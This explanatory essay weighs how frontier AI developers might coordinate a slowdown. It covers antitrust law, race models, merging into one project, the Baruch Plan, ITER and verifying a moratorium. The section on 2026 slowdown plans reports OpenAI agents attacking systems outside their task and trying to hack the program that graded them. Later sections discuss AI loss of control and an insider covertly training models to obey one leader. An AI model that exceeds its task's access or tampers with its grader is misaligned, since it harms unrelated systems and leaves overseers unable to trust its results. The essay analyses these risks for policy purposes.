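But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and the promise would be hardest to apply in a close race. Suppose OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance. Anthropic would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could say it expected to get there first. If Anthropic had made the same promise and thought it was ahead, both would keep racing.

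The promise has also become much more expensive to keep. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no investors expecting a return. It now has many, and helping a competitor win could destroy much of the value of their shares. The law allows OpenAI's directors to put the mission before shareholders on safety issues, so they could keep the promise, but employees with valuable shares might resist, as they did in 2023. The old board's brief merger talks with Anthropic that November are the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival, and they arose from a crisis over Altman.

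### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum is a nonprofit industry body that funds safety research, publishes technical guidance and helps members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is typical of its guidance. For instance, it describes how a developer could ask novices to simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success would indicate how much the model might help a real attacker.

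Shared methods like these are useful because developers could hardly agree on when a model is too dangerous if each measured danger differently. But membership doesn't oblige a company to stop when a test goes badly. The forum can't inspect a member company's laboratory, fine the company or delay its models, and a developer that dislikes even these light expectations can decline to join.

### The 2026 plans to slow down together

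In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which argued that the world should keep the option of slowing AI down. In its main commitment, quoted by Gizmodo, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if there were systems for checking compliance and other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Favaro and Clark admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

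Conditional promises to slow down can leave every developer waiting for the others. If three developers each offer to slow down once the other two have done so, none of them will slow down until somebody can confirm what the others are doing.

Amodei tried to solve this problem in September. He had become more worried, partly because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and watch how it trained its models. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did, and has begun working with them.

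With evaluators in place, companies in democratic countries could agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan includes talks with China but not a complete halt to training.

Other leading developers quickly supported the idea. White reported more mixed reactions from policymakers in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, and Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. A company also gives up little by expressing public support until it has to postpone something.

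The speed limit in Amodei's November proposal to Congress is meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve their successors with little human involvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats the speed limit separately from Amodei's broader proposal to pace the frontier, and notes that OpenAI also wants to pace. Anthropic is thus asking lawmakers to limit the process on which its business plan depends. This is consistent if Anthropic fears slowing down alone but would accept a limit on everyone, and the request is more credible because Anthropic would lose something too.

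### The antitrust obstacle

American law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down for its own reasons, even if its rivals do the same, but companies that agree to slow down are limiting what customers can buy.

A safety motive does not fully protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly because low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. There is also reason to distrust slowdowns that companies arrange among themselves. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case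 that year. An agreement between AI developers could likewise hold back better safeguards if it limited competition over safety as well as capability.

On 18 September 2026, soon after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying customers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

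The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and several executives saying that slower progress would be good is not one. Amodei's remark suggests that he thought the companies still needed permission. Altman's remark is more awkward because a court could read it as willingness to go ahead without permission.

Even a weak antitrust case could make companies cautious about cooperating. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $480 million, which antitrust law would triple to $1.44 billion. Because of that risk, companies' lawyers may tell executives not to discuss the timing of models at all.

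The companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to organise safety talks.

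Whether the agreement would create a moat depends on whom it would bind. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller developers could catch up and weaken the leaders' position. If the agreement also restrained companies that were far behind, or set conditions that only rich ones could meet, it would protect the leaders. An exemption could exclude smaller developers, forbid any discussion of prices, require a government official to attend meetings and expire after a year or two.

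The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of the work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Sharing a method for detecting biological risks is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but agreeing that nobody will train a larger model before July probably would. OpenAI's Charter promise falls somewhere in between. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but an agreement to combine its work with Anthropic's could look like a merger of two leading competitors.

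If Congress itself limited how fast developers could advance AI, they would not need an exemption to comply, and they can already lobby together for such a law. But Congress has not passed one, and an American law would not cover developers that operate only in China. So far the American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller measure than an agreement on how fast either country may develop AI.

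## Is one shared project safer than several?

Developers that cannot agree to slow down could merge instead. A single project would have no rivals to lose customers to, so it could spend another year on tests. But whoever ran it would have more power than any developer has now, and there would be no outside developers of similar systems to notice its mistakes.

How much a merger would reduce risk depends partly on how far an accident would spread. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of losing control of a very powerful AI. With four independent projects, the chance of at least one such failure is about 19%. If one failure would ruin the world, a single project looks much safer. Having several projects helps when failures are serious but recoverable, such as a model that gives hospitals bad advice. Four projects would probably make different mistakes, and a hospital could switch to another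 supplier, whereas a single project's mistake would reach every hospital at once.

### A model of the race

The best-known argument for having fewer developers comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has four other quantities:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ.
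- **The range of capability (µ)** sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team dislikes losing to another team, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

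The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins 1/n of the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

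s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If their capabilities turn out to be 0.8 and 0.5, the stronger team wins by 0.3 to 0.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium is s = c / (en − e + 1), which here is half the team's capability. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and the weaker one 0.25. The stronger team still wins, but now with a 60% chance of disaster.

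If both teams know both capabilities, the highest safety level the stronger team can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. Here that is 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. If it chose 0.35, the weaker team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05. The weaker team would do so because, at this level of enmity, it would rather have a 5% chance of succeeding than let its rival win.

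The average risk over all possible capabilities is 67% in both cases where the teams know something. The table shows results from the paper's formulas for other numbers of teams and levels of enmity, with µ = 1 throughout.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
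| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ, the importance of skill, set to 5 and enmity set to 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still concluded that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

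Some of the model's assumptions favour merging. In the model, a single team has no rivals, so it chooses complete safety, which by definition removes all risk. A real monopoly might not know how to build a safe system, however long it took. The model also ignores misuse, so an AI that its builders used to rule everyone else would count as a success. And teams in the model cannot help one another by finding flaws or publishing better methods.

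Even on these assumptions, merging can fail to reduce the risk if it makes the remaining rival more hostile. Suppose five developers with an enmity of 0.5 know one another's capabilities, which gives a risk of 67%. Four of them merge, and the fifth, now facing one giant competitor, comes to see that competitor's success as a disaster. There are now two teams with an enmity of 1, and the risk is still 67%. The merged project would probably have a bigger lead than this calculation allows, which would lower the risk, but having fewer teams would not be enough on its own.

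### A common rule could do much of the same work

More recent models support the worry that more competing laboratories mean more danger, but they weaken the case for a merger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but counts only its own share of the extra danger. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they stayed separate but were held to a common limit on the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk.

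The laboratories in this example remain separate companies. If a government could impose the limit, a merger would add little safety, at least in the model. But the limit has to apply to speed. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would reduce the risk only to about 54%, because each would still gain as much by going faster. Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none of them could get ahead. In practice they would keep some research secret, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

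*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed, and that consolidation can sometimes help. But adding a developer can help too, if it is a public project that puts safety first. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that private competitors might respond by becoming more careful. Competition can even make companies too slow, as *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows, because some may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

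The 2013 result that knowledge is dangerous also depends on the assumption that teams choose their precautions only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, so both can hold back for fear of starting a race. Secrecy makes this harder, since a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This model is closer to how AI developers behave, so its result is probably the better guide. *Information Hazards in AI Races* adds that a developer that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and raise the risk, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. Outside evaluators who reported each developer's progress might therefore make a race less intense without requiring developers to merge.

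### Who would control the project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries combined their AGI projects. Forethought finds the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. Forethought has also published a design for an international project, but here it prefers improving whichever arrangement emerges to pushing for a merger.

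Competing developers check one another because they have the expertise to spot misconduct and often gain by exposing it. They also need customers, so they sell powerful AI to the public instead of keeping it to themselves. A single project could reserve its best systems for its own use and the government's.

The worst possibility is a coup. Someone inside the project could secretly train its models to obey one leader, and the government might then give those models control of weapons or police systems. Suppose any competent group of outside experts had a 40% chance of noticing. With three independent groups, the chance that at least one noticed would be 78%. These figures may be too high, because rival developers can't inspect each other's models very closely, but a country with only one project would have fewer people able to inspect its models.

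In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval. Each company head can release a model that other people might use to harm millions. Keeping the companies separate therefore leaves a few people with a lot of power, but merging them into one project under the president's control would give one person even more.

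Supporters of a shared project can reply that power will become concentrated anyway. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, if AI then improves quickly enough. That project could belong to a private company. If somebody is going to have that much power, a body that several governments control seems preferable to one company or one president.

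The project's founders could also limit its power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, making it publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, because a very powerful project could ignore the rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. An international project would be easier to limit than a national one, because its members would not fully trust each other and would want their own experts inside and some physical means of stopping the others from seizing the models.

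### Would China race harder?

The race with China would continue even if Western developers merged. Pooling their computing power could give the United States a longer lead, which it could later use to pause development. But China might merge its own developers in response. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a merger would let it reach AGI six months sooner. If China's merger saved nine months, the American lead would shrink to three, and both countries would have less time to prepare.

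Forethought gives other reasons why the lead might not grow. A giant project could be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to delay it, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Even with a large lead, the project might not pause, because a government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop while it was winning.

American officials have mostly talked about a national project as a way to develop AI faster. Gibbons recalls that in 2024 a commission reporting to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A project with that purpose would still have a rival to beat, so it would lack the main safety benefit of merging.

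*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A long American lead could make China more reckless instead of persuading it to give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in the race helped explain unsafe choices. However, the race was short and simple, and the researchers found this pattern in exploratory analyses, not preplanned tests.

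### Is one project easier to protect?

A thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model. If four developers each have a 10% chance of losing their best model in a given year, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. A single project would be safer than the four together even if its risk were three times that of each developer.

Forethought expects a merged project to have more money for security and better help from the government. But it would be a more attractive target, so attackers might start earlier and try harder. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. The government could instead give separate companies the same help and require strict security from all of them. On balance, a merger seems more likely to keep out criminals than to keep out China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended project and would have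 a stronger motive to attack a merged one.

The Manhattan Project shows how one organisation's misjudgement can expose a project's secrets. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication partly to justify the project's cost, and wrongly thought the account would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first edition also mentioned an unexpected problem in the reactors that made plutonium. Groves had that passage cut from the second edition, but Soviet officials noticed the deletion when they compared the two.

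A project that included China would have fewer secrets to keep from it. The United States offered the Soviet Union a similar arrangement in 1946.

### What the Baruch Plan offered

The United States then had the world's only atomic bombs. A government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to prevent an arms race. They concluded that inspections would not be enough and proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and other bomb material and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

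Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. He left most mining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The original version relied more on openness and cooperation, as Los Alamos National Laboratory points out. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces, Baruch conceded that no safeguards were guaranteed to stop a determined aggressor from building a bomb.

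The Soviet Union proposed a ban instead. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, and each country would have punished its own violators. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

The order of the steps was a serious problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until the end, so it could have left the process early having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that his country was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their uranium supplies and their scientific progress, before deciding whether to continue the game. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

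Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Many American officials valued their nuclear monopoly and expected it to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

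An AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake of putting its steps in the wrong order. Suppose it began with a census of every country's advanced chips while the United States kept training larger models. China would reveal what it had and fall further behind. A fairer treaty would have the leading country stop its largest training runs when the census began, though that country would lose part of its lead if the talks failed.

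A monopoly can also make war more tempting. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war. A country with the only advanced AI project might also consider attacking a rival before it catches up, and the rival might attack the project's data centres first.

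### What ITER shows about joint projects

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is an example of rivals agreeing to build something together. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. At their 1985 summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev resolved to develop fusion energy, and the members set up the organisation by treaty in 2006.

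The project has been slow and expensive. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the United States left in 1998 over the €10 billion price. The partners halved the cost with a new design, but by 2010 the estimate had risen to about €15 billion. They also spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build. In 2024 ITER postponed its first operation from 2025 to 2034, at an extra cost of €5 billion. It now expects to start using its main fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, in 2039, 54 years after the summit.

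The 2025 milestone would have been a brief and mostly symbolic test, so ITER's postponement to 2034 is less serious than it sounds. According to ITER (2024), experiments with the main fuel will start about four years later than previously planned. Barabaschi (2025), the project's director-general, claims that the project has since been working with unprecedented efficiency.

International management explains only part of ITER's trouble. The pandemic disrupted suppliers, cooling pipes cracked, and the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding. But ITER's members contribute parts as well as money, so a late or faulty part from one country can hold up the rest. A shared AI project could avoid much of this by buying standard chips and building many similar data centres, whereas ITER needs parts such as magnet coils that are 17 metres tall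 and weigh about 360 tonnes each.

Delays would matter much more to an AI project with competitors. If training costs keep growing at their recent rate, a budget that pays for a leading model today will cover less than 1% of the cost of one in four years. An exclusive project would not have to keep up with anyone, and its founders might even welcome the slow pace, but its members would have to tolerate it. The United States could leave ITER and return five years later without doing much damage, whereas a country that left an AI monopoly could restart the race with its scientists and what they had learned.

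ITER is also somewhat encouraging, because the United States, China and Russia have remained partners despite their political conflicts. But fusion research is easier for them to share because none of them expects it to decide a war.

### Taking over an existing industry

When governments founded CERN and ITER, no company was selling particle physics research or fusion power, so neither project had to displace an industry. AI companies already have customers, shareholders and large debts. Zaidi and Dafoe list private control as one of the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology, which governments funded and owned.

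An exclusive project would have to buy these companies, take them over or forbid their most advanced work. Buying OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking in December 2026 would cost $1.25 trillion. A ban on training more powerful models would be cheaper and let companies keep selling their existing ones. But investors have paid for the expected profits from future models, so they would lose a great deal and lobby hard against the ban.

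Governments might accept such losses after a terrible accident. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans can win serious support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis, though the support in 1946 was often brief or insincere. Hiroshima had shown everyone what atomic weapons could do. A severe AI accident might persuade governments in the same way, but it could also be the disaster the project was supposed to prevent. Negotiating the rules beforehand would make sense, even if nobody is ready to sign them.

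### Could inspectors verify a moratorium?

An exclusive project needs inspectors, and they would have a harder job than nuclear weapons inspectors. Other countries can detect a bomb test from a distance, and governments can control nuclear materials without disrupting much of the economy. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look just like one that runs ordinary software.

Very large training runs are still hard to hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan for an international project, would keep about 290,000 of these chips busy for 100 days. Inspectors could look for the enormous electricity use and track sales of advanced chips. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, about 11,000 chips would be enough after three years. Inspectors would then have to watch many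 more buildings, including some owned by ordinary businesses.

An inspector who can see enough to rule out secret training may also see military work, trade secrets or weaknesses that would help an attacker. A similar problem helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Equipment that reported only the size of a training run would reveal less, but governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

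The quality of these inspections should affect whether governments choose one project or several. If inspectors can reliably measure how fast each developer is advancing, governments can impose a common speed limit and keep several developers, which avoids much of the danger of concentrated power. If inspectors can detect only that a large training run is happening, a single project is easier to police, because any such run outside it breaks the rules.
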